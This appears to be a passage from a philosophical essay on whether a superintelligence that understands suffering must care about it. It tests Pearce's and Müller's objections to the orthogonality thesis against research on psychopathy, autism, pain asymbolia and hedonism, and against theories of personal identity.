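His first question was whether a feeling can be separated from its effect on motivation, so that someone could be in anguish without wanting it to stop. Bensinger mentioned David Lewis's idea of "mad pain", which feels like ordinary pain but has none of its usual causes and effects. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) explains that a simple functionalist thinks pain is a state that things like injury cause and that tends to cause things like wincing and avoidance. On that view, a state that doesn't tend to make anyone avoid anything can't be pain, which helps Pearce. A simple identity theorist thinks pain is a particular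 state of the nervous system, which leaves more room for pain that doesn't motivate.

Bensinger's second question was whether you need to have a feeling to know everything about it. Perhaps a machine could represent a cow's pain without feeling it, or through a quite different experience. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, discussed a similar problem about Vegemite. Lessons in chemistry and physiology can't teach you what it tastes like, however many you take. People who taste it seem to learn a fact that the lessons left out, but Lewis thought they instead gain abilities, such as recognizing the taste, imagining it, and predicting whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

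Lewis compared us to a device that can store descriptions of patterns but can recognize a pattern only after it has been shown an example. If the device has a complete description of a pattern it has never been shown, it has all the information about that pattern and lacks only the ability to recognize it. If Lewis is right, a Clippy that has never felt pain may be in the same position. It can't imagine pain, but it may know every fact about it, and it can predict people's behaviour without imagining what they feel.

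Lewis, who was defending materialism, admitted that it would be a defeat to accept that the lessons leave out a kind of information. Pearce has no reason to share that worry, and he can say that the taster does learn a new fact. One commenter similarly doubted that Clippy could learn that pain *hurts* just by observing which stimulus produces which response. That doubt seems reasonable, but even if Clippy is missing a fact, learning it might not change Clippy's goal.

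Pearce's objection works only if he is right about both of Bensinger's questions. Complete knowledge of pain must require feeling it, and feeling it must bring a motive to stop it. The simulated workers show that this motive must also belong to the part of the machine that chooses its actions. Functionalism supports only some of this. It makes pain motivating by definition, but it also suggests that a machine could learn all about pain by studying its causes and effects, without feeling it.

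### What depends on the word "understand"

Some participants thought they and Pearce disagreed only about the meaning of "understanding". One commenter said that understanding someone's pain could mean being able to predict how they will behave, also knowing what the pain is like, or sympathizing with them as well.

Another commenter described a Clippy that is hopeless with machinery but works as a village's psychotherapist. The villagers make paperclips by hand in exchange for its excellent advice. It plainly understands them in the first sense and might also in the second, but nothing in the story suggests that it cares about them.

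Pearce objected that wanting to know what it is like to be a bat is more than wanting to predict where the bat will fly. That is a fair defence of the second sense of "understand". But if he uses the word in the third sense, then "Clippy doesn't understand suffering" mostly means that Clippy doesn't care about suffering, and Yudkowsky agrees that it doesn't.

Pearce may mean that a machine without sympathy would be worse at predicting people, or that nobody could build a machine whose accurate models of pain do not influence its choices. Either claim would make the disagreement more than verbal, because it would concern what machines can do, and a working design could refute it. Pearce did not establish either claim in the exchange.

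He also suggested treating minds with a pleasure-pain axis separately from hypothetical paperclip maximizers. For biological minds, he still thought there was a strong case that rational agents would tend to get rid of suffering. He said he struggled with the notion of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, but he conceded that if one is "feasible and even probable", the orthogonality thesis is most likely true. Feasibility alone would be enough, since the thesis is only that such a machine is possible.

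## What human cases show about feeling, understanding and caring

In the LessWrong argument, one commenter cited psychopaths as proof that a person can understand suffering without caring about it. Pearce replied that psychopaths have a profound cognitive deficit. He also compared Clippy to an autistic person and used heroin to argue that pleasure is more than an urge to seek pleasure.

Lockwood (2016), in *The anatomy of empathy*, distinguishes cognitive empathy, affective empathy and empathic concern, which people often confuse. Suppose your friend breaks her wrist. Cognitive empathy is working out that she is in pain and frightened. Affective empathy is feeling some of her distress yourself, while knowing that it comes from her. Empathic concern is feeling *for* her, usually with a wish to help. Lockwood points out that you can feel concern without sharing her distress at all. Pearce argues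 from affective empathy to concern.

### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy tend to have shallow emotions, feel little remorse and manipulate others. A common theory is that they recognise other people's feelings normally but don't share them, which would explain how they can charm people and then hurt them. Some evidence supports this. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners tried to identify emotions from photographs of eyes, and their scores were almost unrelated to how psychopathic they were.

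Larger reviews find a deficit in both abilities. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. People who scored higher in psychopathy were 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy (sharing others' feelings) and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy (recognising them). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more psychopathic group scores below about 66% of the comparison group on affective empathy and about 59% on cognitive empathy.

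People with psychopathic traits may lack empathy partly because they don't understand their own emotions. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) reports questionnaire results from 315 members of the public and 50 patients in a forensic hospital. Difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings partly accounted for the link between psychopathy and low empathy. Questionnaires can't establish which causes which, but the result fits Pearce's view that callous people are missing something.

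However, an average deficit isn't enough to support Pearce's view. If even one psychopath recognises feelings as well as other people do and doesn't care, then recognising feelings doesn't guarantee caring about them. Pearce could accept this and say that real understanding requires sharing the feeling, so the more important question is whether psychopaths can share other people's feelings.

Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes an experiment by Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues on 18 offenders with psychopathy and a control group. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. They first watched the clips as they would watch a favourite film, then watched again after the researchers asked them to try to feel what one of the people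 in the clip was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, including slapping them, to find which brain regions responded to the real experience.

Those regions were less active in the offenders than in the control group when the offenders only watched, but the difference almost disappeared when they tried to empathise. According to Yandell in *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, Keysers told the BBC that psychopaths have a switch for empathy that seems to be off by default. In *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, Keysers and Gazzola therefore distinguish the ability to empathise from the inclination to do so, and suggest that the inclination may better predict whether a person will make a sacrifice to help someone.

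Pearce can point out that the offenders ordinarily shared other people's pain less, so a psychopath who is hurting someone may well not be representing the victim's pain. But the offenders were able to share it and mostly didn't. A superintelligence with the same control over its empathy could learn what agony is like and then turn its empathy off.

Medical Xpress mentions a worse possibility, that psychopaths use empathy to win people over but not when they hurt them. Nobody had established that they switch empathy on and off this way without being asked. The experiment measured brain activity, so it can't show whether trying to empathise made anyone kinder. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls even the conclusion that psychopaths can empathise on request "somewhat speculative", because the evidence is purely neural.

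A larger experiment had a different result. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners while they looked at pictures of hands and feet, some in painful situations such as a finger caught in a door. The prisoners had to imagine each situation happening either to themselves or to someone else. The 37 most psychopathic men responded strongly when they imagined their own pain. In the anterior insula, a region involved in the unpleasantness of pain, they responded more than the least psychopathic men. When they imagined someone else's pain, they responded less.

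The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Meffert's team asked people to try to feel what another person felt, whereas Decety's asked them only to imagine the injury happening to someone else. A psychopath could imagine that without trying to empathise.

If Decety's team is right, these men are evidence against Pearce's view. Unlike the doctor who can't feel pain, they seem to have a vivid idea of what a crushed finger feels like but not to apply it to other people. Pearce can say that they still fail to represent the *other* person's pain, but then they lack the habit of applying what they know, and he would have to show that greater intelligence supplies it.

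The most psychopathic men also had more activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to expected rewards, when they imagined others in pain. Decety and colleagues suggest that the men may have enjoyed imagining this, but activity in one brain region is weak evidence of what someone is feeling. The anterior insula isn't specific to pain either, since it responds to many kinds of striking events.

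Other studies disagree on whether psychopaths respond less at all, so I wouldn't rely much on any single brain scan study. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, psychopathic offenders who watched violent scenes had stronger responses than healthy controls in the insula and the cingulate cortex, another region linked to pain. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* combined eight studies and found essentially no overall correlation between psychopathy and emotional responsiveness (−0.01).

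### Autism

Pearce told LessWrong commenters that Clippy has an "off-the-scale AQ", meaning an extremely high score on a questionnaire about autistic traits. He described it as a rule-follower obsessed with paperclips, and contrasted it with highly social minds that could also become superintelligent. He said that if we met someone today who wanted to maximise paperclips, we would think of autism.

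The comparison fits Clippy's narrow interest but not its indifference to others. In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Jones, Happé and colleagues tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Of these, 21 had psychopathic tendencies, 21 were autistic, 23 had conduct problems without psychopathic tendencies, and 31 were a comparison group.

One test of mind-reading was a story about a boy who hides chocolate from a girl, without knowing that she has seen him. The boys being tested had to say where he thinks she will look. In another test, they described cartoons of two triangles that moved as if one were, for example, tricking the other. The autistic boys did worse than the comparison group on both tests. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did about as well as the comparison group, and all of them got full marks on the chocolate story. But every group scored close to the maximum on that story, so it was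 too easy to be very informative.

To measure concern, the researchers asked how much the boys would care about the results of hurting another boy, including making him feel bad. When the aggression was a way of getting something, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about the victim's feelings than the comparison group did. The autistic boys' answers were similar to the comparison group's. The questions stated what the victim felt, so the autistic boys didn't have to work it out. What the boys said they would care about may differ from what they would do.

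The autistic boys had trouble knowing what others were thinking, but when they were told, they cared roughly as much as other boys did. Clippy knows what others are thinking but doesn't care. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* notes that autistic people may hurt others inadvertently because they misread them. Clippy doesn't misread anyone, so if it resembles any of these boys, it resembles the ones with psychopathic tendencies, though it needn't share their motives.

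Not every study finds ordinary emotional empathy in autism. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* describes the results as inconsistent, partly because some researchers measure compassion and others measure how upset people themselves become. In *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, the brain responses of 20 autistic men to other people's emotional expressions were unusual in some ways, but less so than those of 19 psychopathic offenders. There is still little basis for treating autism as a model of an intelligence that understands people and doesn't care about them.

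The boys with psychopathic tendencies also said they would feel less fear themselves in frightening situations. Pearce could use this, since someone who rarely feels afraid may have a poor idea of what fear is like. But that explanation doesn't fit the prisoners who reacted strongly to the thought of their own pain.

### Mirror-touch synaesthesia

Pearce uses mirror-touch synaesthesia as his model for a mind that feels everyone's pain. Michael Banissy and colleagues (2009) screened 567 students and estimated that about 1.6% of people have it.

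Researchers usually test whether people really feel the touches they see by touching a woman on her left cheek, for example, while she watches someone else being touched, then asking where she felt the real touch. If the touch she sees is on the other side, a mirror-touch synaesthete tends to answer more slowly or make a particular kind of mistake, such as reporting a touch on both cheeks. This would be hard to fake consistently.

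The evidence that people with mirror-touch synaesthesia have more empathy is mixed. Banissy and Jamie Ward, in *Mirror-touch synesthesia is linked with empathy* (2007), compared ten synaesthetes with people without the condition. The synaesthetes scored higher on questions about emotional reactions to others, but not on questions about understanding others or social skills. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2016) tested a larger group of synaesthetes, some of whom were autistic, and found no general increase in empathy.

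Few researchers have tested whether synaesthetes are kinder. Kalliopi Ioumpa and colleagues (2019) asked 18 synaesthetes, all women, to divide money between themselves and another player, and they gave away more than a control group did. That is encouraging, but giving a stranger more money doesn't show that someone is unable to harm others.

Pearce can rightly say that these people share only a faint and partial version of what others feel, so their cases don't refute his prediction about a mind that shares all of it. They don't support it much either, because we would have to assume that a modest and disputed effect in humans becomes irresistible in a very different mind.

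### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that the brain handles wanting something and liking it in partly separate ways. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as babies do, and researchers use this as a sign of liking. When Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Animals with raised dopamine work harder for a treat but don't appear to enjoy it more. Liking depends more on opioids acting in small areas that researchers call hedonic hotspots.

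Yudkowsky argued on LessWrong that the appeal of happiness comes from an instruction in the brain to seek more of it. Pearce responded by asking whether a mind without motivation could still feel bliss. He had heard that injected heroin produces "pure bliss without desire", and said that disabling the dopamine system and applying opioids directly to the brain's hedonic hotspots could do the same. If bliss can occur without desire, happiness can't just be an instruction to seek happiness.

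Yudkowsky said he was near the limit of what he could be confident about, but gave two answers. The first was that heroin does create desire, though only after the high. Someone who is high may want nothing, but when the drug wears off, remembering the bliss makes them want it again. He didn't see how the experience could count as positive reinforcement without a preference like this.

His second answer was about a "superBuddhist", his name for someone who has permanently lost all desire, even the desire to think one thought rather than another. Yudkowsky thought this person could no longer be happy either. We might envy the superBuddhist because we imagine being in that state while still having desires. The same signal would be a pleasure worth repeating in our brains, but the superBuddhist has lost everything that would make it a pleasure.

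The first answer is plausible for heroin users, but it doesn't settle whether the bliss itself includes any desire. The second is harder to test, because a person with no desires wouldn't want to tell us how they felt.

Pearce and Yudkowsky each defended a view that helps the other's argument. If bliss can exist without any motivation, as Pearce suggested, then a machine could feel bliss, know exactly what it is like and still not pursue it. If happiness always involves motivation, as Yudkowsky holds, then a mind that felt happiness would be moved by it, which is part of what Pearce's argument requires. Yudkowsky can accept this because his Clippy predicts happiness without feeling it.

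Pearce can answer this objection, because Berridge's "wanting" is a pull like the one a smoker feels at the sight of a cigarette, which differs from deciding that something is worth having. A mind without that pull might still recognise bliss as good and calmly plan to create more of it. But Pearce would then have to show that every mind that felt bliss would make such plans, and we can't learn that from the rats.

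### Pain asymbolia

Pearce's case relies more on agony than on bliss, so the closest human test is pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, often to the insula. Patients can say that a pinprick hurts, and where, but they don't pull their hand away and may even smile. Some also ignore threats, such as someone pretending to hit them.

Philosophers disagree about whether these patients are suffering. Nikola Grahek, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, argued that ordinary pain has several components and that asymbolics still feel the sensation but have lost the unpleasantness. If Grahek is right, Pearce can reply that the patients aren't indifferent to suffering, because they aren't suffering, and that a mind that knew pain only as they do would not know what agony is like.

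In *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), Colin Klein argues that patients with pain asymbolia feel normal pain but no longer care about their bodies, so the pain doesn't move them. This would also explain why they ignore threats, which involve no pain. On this view, feeling pain isn't enough to make someone want it to stop. They also have to care about what the pain signals, and a superintelligence might not.

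David Bain combined the two views in *Pains That Don't Hurt* (2014). He agrees with Klein that asymbolics have stopped caring about their bodies, but he thinks this is why their pain is no longer unpleasant. Pearce could accept that they aren't suffering, but he wants the awfulness of pain to make a mind care. If Bain is right, a mind must already care about something for its pain to be awful.

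## The claim that the badness of suffering is an objective fact

Even if agony is awful for everyone who feels it, critics of the orthogonality thesis still have to show that this awfulness is an objective moral fact, which any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover. Pain seems subjective, but the philosopher Neil Sinhababu points out in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024) that "subjective" can just mean "inside the mind". A toothache is subjective in that sense, but whether you have one isn't a matter of opinion. Hedonist realists believe that the toothache's badness is an equally plain fact.

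### Müller's argument from certainty

In *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, Jonatas Müller begins by arguing that because people are biologically very similar, at least some of them must be mistaken when their values conflict. He makes an exception for tastes. One person may love opera and another hate it, but both value enjoyment. Masochists fit this pattern too, because they like pain only in special settings where it brings them good feelings or relief. They don't, for example, put their hands in boiling water.

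Müller then argues that we know the value of feelings better than that of anything else. If you enjoy kissing someone, you can't be wrong about the enjoyment, even if you are wrong about the other person. He thinks the goodness of the enjoyment is part of what you feel, so you can be just as certain of it. But you have to infer that equality or knowledge is good, and he accepts such inferences only if equality or knowledge leads to good feelings for someone. He thinks a superintelligence would easily understand this and so would make good feelings its goal.

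Müller challenged his readers to defend a value that doesn't reduce to feelings. One replied that they wanted to know more about the future, even though they didn't expect to use the knowledge and could get more pleasure from spending their time in other ways. They were sure that no argument would make them give up this desire. Müller has to say that this reader is making a mistake, but it is hard to explain what the mistake is.

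### Shulman's questions

Carl Shulman, the commenter who had restated Müller's argument in five points, asked why it applies to pleasure but not to other things people feel directly, such as anger or a sense of fairness. Müller answered that anger is real as a feeling but is also about the outside world and can be wrong about it. For example, you might be furious with a colleague for stealing your lunch and then find that you left it at home. A good feeling, in his view, isn't about the outside world, so it can't be wrong in this way.

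This works for anger about a stolen lunch, but less well for fairness. Someone can approve of an equal society when she imagines one without making that kind of mistake. Müller said that values like hers still need justification, whereas good feelings are "directly verified as good". But she directly verifies only that the feeling is pleasant. The claim that everyone has a reason to promote it goes beyond the feeling, just as her belief in equality does.

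Shulman also asked by what standard other desires are errors. If you assume the point of desire is pleasure, then a desire that brings less pleasure is a mistake. But you could equally assume the point is reproduction, since evolution gave us our desires, and then a happy couple using contraception would be making a mistake. Müller said he meant error in the sense of Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what we would want if we were more intelligent and had thought harder about our values. This standard doesn't support his argument, because it starts from what someone already wants, and Clippy would presumably still want paperclips.

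Finally, Shulman questioned how Müller gets from a moral axiom to a prediction about machines. Müller asserts that only conscious experiences have value, but other philosophers assert just as flatly that other things do too. Shulman asked how better working memory or faster thought would settle this disagreement. Müller replied to another commenter that a general superintelligence would also surpass humans at philosophy, and that maximizing paperclips would be "terribly stupid, philosophically". Here Müller assumes that his own answer to the philosophical question is correct.

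Müller also told Shulman that by "value" he meant ethical value, "but not necessarily impact on behavior or motivation". So even if he is right about value, he needs a separate reason to think that a superintelligence would act on it. His reason was that a superintelligence would be rational, and that what is ethically good is by definition what one rationally ought to do. A commenter objected that this argument is circular, because if being rational includes being ethical, then making a superintelligence rational is exactly as hard as making it friendly.

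### Pearce's version

In a May 2025 interview, Pearce said that agony and despair are "self-intimatingly bad", meaning that feeling them is enough to know that they are bad. He thinks that agony is bad for anyone, anywhere, and that most people fail to see this.

Pearce compared pain with colour. He finds it conceivable, though doubtful, that aliens see colours the other way round from us, but he thinks they couldn't have evolved an inverted pleasure-pain axis. He concluded that value and disvalue are objective features of reality, which he said runs counter to the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maximizer and a paperclip minimizer are equally conceivable, and nothing in the world makes one of them right, whereas Pearce thinks the world does make it right to prefer bliss to agony.

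Pearce is probably right about the aliens, since animals that enjoyed being burned wouldn't live long. But that shows only that pain is useful when it accompanies injury, and we can't infer anything from it about a mind that engineers designed. Pearce may instead mean that no creature could feel agony and be drawn to it, because agony by its nature repels whoever has it. That would be a fact about the sufferer's own motives, and it wouldn't give anyone else a reason to help.

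### Sinhababu's case for trusting only introspection

Academic philosophers have defended similar views more carefully. Sinhababu starts with an argument that we should give up all our moral beliefs:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree about morality a great deal.
3. When many people are wrong about a topic, we should keep only those beliefs about it that we formed in a reliable way.
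4. If there is widespread error about morality, we have no reliable way of forming moral beliefs.
5. So there is widespread error about morality (from 1 and 2).
6. So we should keep only those moral beliefs that we formed in a reliable way (from 3 and 5).
7. But we have no reliable way of forming moral beliefs (from 4 and 5).
8. So we should give up all our moral beliefs (from 6 and 7).

As an example of how deep moral disagreement goes, he cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with their mistress's suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks this needs avenging, and the hanging is part of the happy ending.

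Sinhababu thinks the argument goes wrong only at step 4, because one reliable method remains, phenomenal introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like. If you look at a lemon and attend to your experience of yellow, you can tell that it is bright. Similarly, he says, if you attend to pleasure, you can tell that it is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something nice and is convinced again. He knows of no other reliable method, so he concludes that we should believe only in the goodness of pleasure, the badness of displeasure and whatever follows from them.

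The argument explains why feelings are special, which Müller struggled to do, but it depends on introspection being able to detect moral value. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu compares introspection to Galileo's telescope, which had proved reliable about distant things on Earth and so deserved trust when it showed moons around Jupiter. However, moons are the kind of thing a telescope can show. Introspection is reliable about how experiences feel, and Sinhababu's opponents dispute that moral goodness is a way of feeling.

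He has a second argument to fill this gap. He defines the good as whatever should please every possible being capable of moral feelings, and says that feelings should be accurate, as eyesight should. He argues that a feeling is accurate when it resembles its object, just as "vroom vroom" is accurate if it sounds like a car. On this view, hope is accurate about other people's pleasure because it is pleasant, and horror is accurate about their suffering because it is unpleasant. This resembles Pearce's reply about sadists and has a similar problem, since a surgeon can be calm about a patient's pain without being mistaken about it.

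Even if both arguments succeed, they are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Sinhababu is a motivational externalist. He thinks that moral beliefs can't motivate anyone without a suitable desire, and that this explains why people keep eating meat while believing that it wrongs animals. On his view, a superintelligence could know that suffering is bad and have no desire to prevent it.

### Rawlette's felt goodness

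Rawlette (2016), in *The feeling of value*, treats value as a quality of conscious experience. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, she says that goodness is the quality that pleasant experiences share, not a further property they happen to have. She calls this quality a feeling of "ought-to-be-ness" and thinks we get our concept of intrinsic goodness from it.

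Rawlette believes that experiences as different as a stab wound and loneliness share a single quality of badness. She points out that people cry from both physical and emotional pain, that the two involve some of the same brain regions, and that opioids ease both physical pain and the distress of animals separated from their group. This is decent evidence that the experiences have something in common, but it doesn't show whether that is moral badness or just unpleasantness.

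She is drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings either of them, though she suspects this is only a strong preference.

Hedonists also disagree with each other about what matters. Rawlette's arguments lead to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who thinks that only preventing suffering matters ethically. He would reject a vast, joyful city whose happiness depended on the torment of one child, while a hedonistic utilitarian would accept it if the joy were great enough. Both philosophers have felt pleasure and pain, so introspection evidently doesn't settle how to weigh them. Two superintelligences that relied on introspection might therefore disagree about whether the city should exist.

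### From "this feels bad" to "anyone should prevent it"

The hedonist argument depends on inferring "this is bad" from "this feels bad to me", and then inferring "anyone should prevent it" from "this is bad". Hume's is–ought gap is a problem for both inferences.

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a conversation between a hedonist and a nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that she can't be wrong about how it feels, but not that pleasure *is* good. Calling pleasure good, in the sense the hedonist needs, means that there is a reason to promote it, which goes beyond describing the experience. Likewise, she can know everything about how a toothache feels and still deny that anyone has a reason to stop it.

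Müller tried to close this gap with a definition. He said that good and bad feelings are data, and so part of what is, but that being good or bad also makes them part of what ought or ought not to be. This argument uses "bad" in two senses. We learn from introspection that the toothache is bad in the sense of unpleasant, but Müller's conclusion requires it to be bad in the sense that it ought not to exist.

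A realist could say that badness is a further property beyond every natural fact, including facts about how experiences feel. Carlsmith replies that introspection then can't detect it. If this property belonged to eating bricks instead of to pain, pain would feel just as it does now, and we would be just as sure that it was bad. Claiming that introspection does detect the property is much bolder than claiming that we know how our own pains feel. Carlsmith notes that the bolder claim would plausibly imply predictions about the moral views of aliens and superintelligent machines.

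Alternatively, a realist could say, like Rawlette, that badness just is the unpleasant quality. This would explain how we detect badness, but the argument would then depend on the definition, which feeling pain can't confirm. Carlsmith tells a story about Phoebe, who has emphatically refused to enter a machine that would give her a more pleasant but illusory life. Her neighbour Allan drugs her and puts her in it anyway. Wendell sees this and thinks that Allan has wronged her. A hedonist might tell Wendell that he is directly aware of how pleasant a hot bath is but not of any wrong done to Phoebe. Wendell could agree and still ask why only pleasantness counts as good.

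G. E. Moore made a similar point with his open question argument. For any natural property, including pleasantness, it seems to make sense to ask whether things that have it are good. Rawlette has to say that it is incoherent to call a pleasure "not good in any way". Yet many people would say that about a torturer's pleasure in his work, and though they may be wrong, they don't seem to be contradicting themselves.

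None of this shows that agony isn't bad. Carlsmith grants that we are unusually convinced that it is bad, and it seems reasonable to rely on that conviction when deciding what to do. But the conviction is then a moral premise of the kind Hume said we need, and a mind can lack this premise without misunderstanding its own experience.

If we accept the premise, the inference from my pain to yours looks sound. Sinhababu argues that if my experience of yellow is bright, an identical experience in your mind must be bright too. By the same reasoning, if my toothache is bad because of how it feels, then so is yours. Müller was more cautious, suggesting that a mind might be 100% certain of its own feelings and 95% certain of other people's, and so give its own slightly more weight in case the others were zombies.

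It's harder to show that anyone should prevent pain than to show that pain is bad. Sinhababu thinks it is true by definition that an action is better, other things being equal, if it leads to a better state of affairs. But an egoist can agree that your toothache is bad and say that only you have a reason to do anything about it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick couldn't refute this position. Reason seemed to him to support both pursuing one's own good and pursuing everyone's, a conflict he called the dualism of practical reason. Müller answers the egoist by denying that there are separate selves, but that argument is distinct from the claim that suffering is objectively bad.

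### Whether evolution explains the belief away

Sharon Street and Richard Joyce argue that evolution gives us reason to distrust our moral beliefs. Most people believe that parents have special duties to their own children. Our ancestors left more descendants if they believed this, whether or not it was true, so our belief is poor evidence that such duties exist. On their argument, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our moral beliefs matched the objective moral facts.

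Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, think this argument undermines egoism and other forms of partiality, which evolution would have encouraged anyway, but not the principle that we should care about everyone's good equally. They therefore resolve Sidgwick's conflict in favour of impartiality.

In *Evolution and impartiality*, Guy Kahane argues that this strategy defeats itself. Our ancestors needed to avoid pain at least as much as they needed to favour themselves. So if an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit partiality, we should also give up our conviction that suffering is bad, which hedonists need. If we can defend that conviction despite its origin, the argument against partiality fails.

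Roger Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, also finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarianism, partly because egoism relies on assumptions about personal identity.

Sinhababu replies that the belief that pleasure is good comes from a more reliable process than other moral beliefs do. Creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed false beliefs about their surroundings and died, so evolution made introspection reliable. The beliefs that pleasure is good and that pain is bad are by-products of this ability.

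Introspection supports the belief that pain *feels* bad, but evolution shaped what we find when we introspect. An animal that didn't feel that its pain had to stop would have left its paw in the fire. We would therefore feel certain that pain must stop even if its badness were not an objective fact, so this certainty is weak evidence that it is one.

Sinhababu and Rawlette can reply to Street that badness is just the unpleasant quality of suffering, so there is no further fact that our evolved beliefs could have missed. This is a good reply, but it leaves very little for Clippy to discover. If "suffering is bad" means only that suffering has this quality, Clippy can accept the claim and still keep making paperclips.

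### Minds that have never felt pain

The hedonists' strongest claim is that we know the badness of pain by feeling it. The more they rely on this claim, the less they can say about a machine that has no feelings. Pearce calls such machines "invincibly ignorant" of the badness of suffering. Sinhababu thinks that without feelings like hope and guilt, we would find goodness as hard to understand as yellow is for someone who has never seen it. A paperclip maximizer fits Rawlette's description of what we would be like if we never felt pleasure or pain: we might still want things and look for them, but we wouldn't have our concept of intrinsic goodness.

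Müller hoped that an unfeeling machine could infer the value of feelings by watching living things. But the machine would then learn about value only indirectly, and he thinks our beliefs about equality and knowledge are less trustworthy because we form them that way. It might also infer only that animals avoid pain and that people call pain bad. Clippy could already use those facts to predict how its factory workers will behave.

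A machine that felt pain could know that its own pain feels bad and reasonably conclude that other minds' pain feels bad to them. To conclude that it should prevent their pain, it would also need a moral premise that most of us assume without noticing. Greater intelligence would help the machine work out what follows from that premise, but the hedonists' arguments don't show that intelligence would supply the premise.

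## Whether seeing through the separate self would make a mind impartial

A mind that knows its own pain is bad can still ask why it should do anything about someone else's. Müller and Pearce answer that this question wrongly assumes a lasting, separate self. If there is no such self, a mind that puts itself first is favouring something that doesn't exist. Selfishness would then be a factual error, and a superintelligence would not make it.

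### Closed, empty and open individualism

The three main views about selves take their names from Daniel Kolak's *I Am You* (2004). Closed individualism is the common-sense view that each of us is a separate person who stays the same person throughout life. Empty individualism holds that nobody stays the same person over time. In the strict version held by Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson, each subject exists only for a moment of experience. Open individualism, which Kolak defends, holds that there is only one person and we are all that person.

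Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a machine that scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. Suppose Ruth uses the machine and it malfunctions, building one copy on Mars and another on the Moon. The copy on Mars gets breakfast, while the copy on the Moon has a tooth pulled without anaesthetic. Both remember being Ruth. Should Ruth dread having the tooth pulled before she steps into the machine?

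A closed individualist has to say that Ruth wakes up in one place or the other, or nowhere. She can't be both copies, because they are two different people. Picking one would be arbitrary, because they have equally good claims to be her. If she is neither, she has died. But many people would say that she would have survived if only the copy on the Moon had been built, and it seems strange that building another copy on Mars could kill her.

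An empty individualist says that neither copy is Ruth, but she would have lost just as much by staying at home, because the woman who woke in her bed the next morning would also have been someone new. An open individualist says that Ruth wakes up in both places, and that she is also the dentist and everyone else, so the toothache will be hers whether or not she uses the machine.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), Gómez-Emilsson says that feeling like the same person from one second to the next is compatible with all three views. The feeling therefore doesn't help us choose between them.

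Parfit was a reductionist about persons. He thought a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected experiences, with no further fact about who someone is. Once we know that both copies have Ruth's memories and character, we have nothing left to discover about which of them is Ruth. He compared such questions to asking whether a club that closes and reopens years later with the same name and rules is the same club or a new one.

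Kolak counts Parfit as an empty individualist, along with Hume and the Buddha. But Parfit thought the connections between Ruth today and Ruth tomorrow were real and could matter a great deal, so he didn't see tomorrow's Ruth as just another stranger.

### Zuboff's case for a single subject

Arnold Zuboff, a philosopher at University College London, argues for open individualism, which he calls universalism. In *One Self* (Zuboff, 1990), he imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. Both receive the same stimulation, so they have the same experience. A scientist swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate. You would seem to stay where you are, since nothing in your experience changes. The same is true as the scientist swaps the other three quarters one by one.

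By then your whole original brain is at the other end of the table. The result is the same as if the scientist had picked up both brains and swapped them, and in that case we would say that you had moved. Zuboff finds it implausible that the way the scientist moved the pieces could decide where you are. He concludes that there was only one subject all along, present in both brains, just as there is only one Huckleberry Finn however many copies of the novel a shop has.

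A reductionist can instead say that there is no fact about which end of the table you are at. The two brains also have identical experiences, so Zuboff still has to show that you are the same person as someone who is nothing like you.

He argues for this mainly from probability. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm out of about 200 million reached the egg first, and the same is true of each of your parents. The chance of all three is about 1 in 8 × 10²⁴, and counting earlier ancestors makes it far smaller. If open individualism is true, you were certain to exist as long as anyone did.

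Zuboff makes the point with a hotel full of sleeping guests in his 2025 book, *Finding Myself*, excerpted in Closer to Truth's *Zuboff’s Universalism*. In the easy game the hosts wake everyone, and in the hard game they wake one guest at random. You wake up and have to guess which game they played. If there are a million guests and you began with no reason to favour either game, the odds are a million to one that they played the easy game. Zuboff thinks finding yourself alive supports open individualism in the same way.

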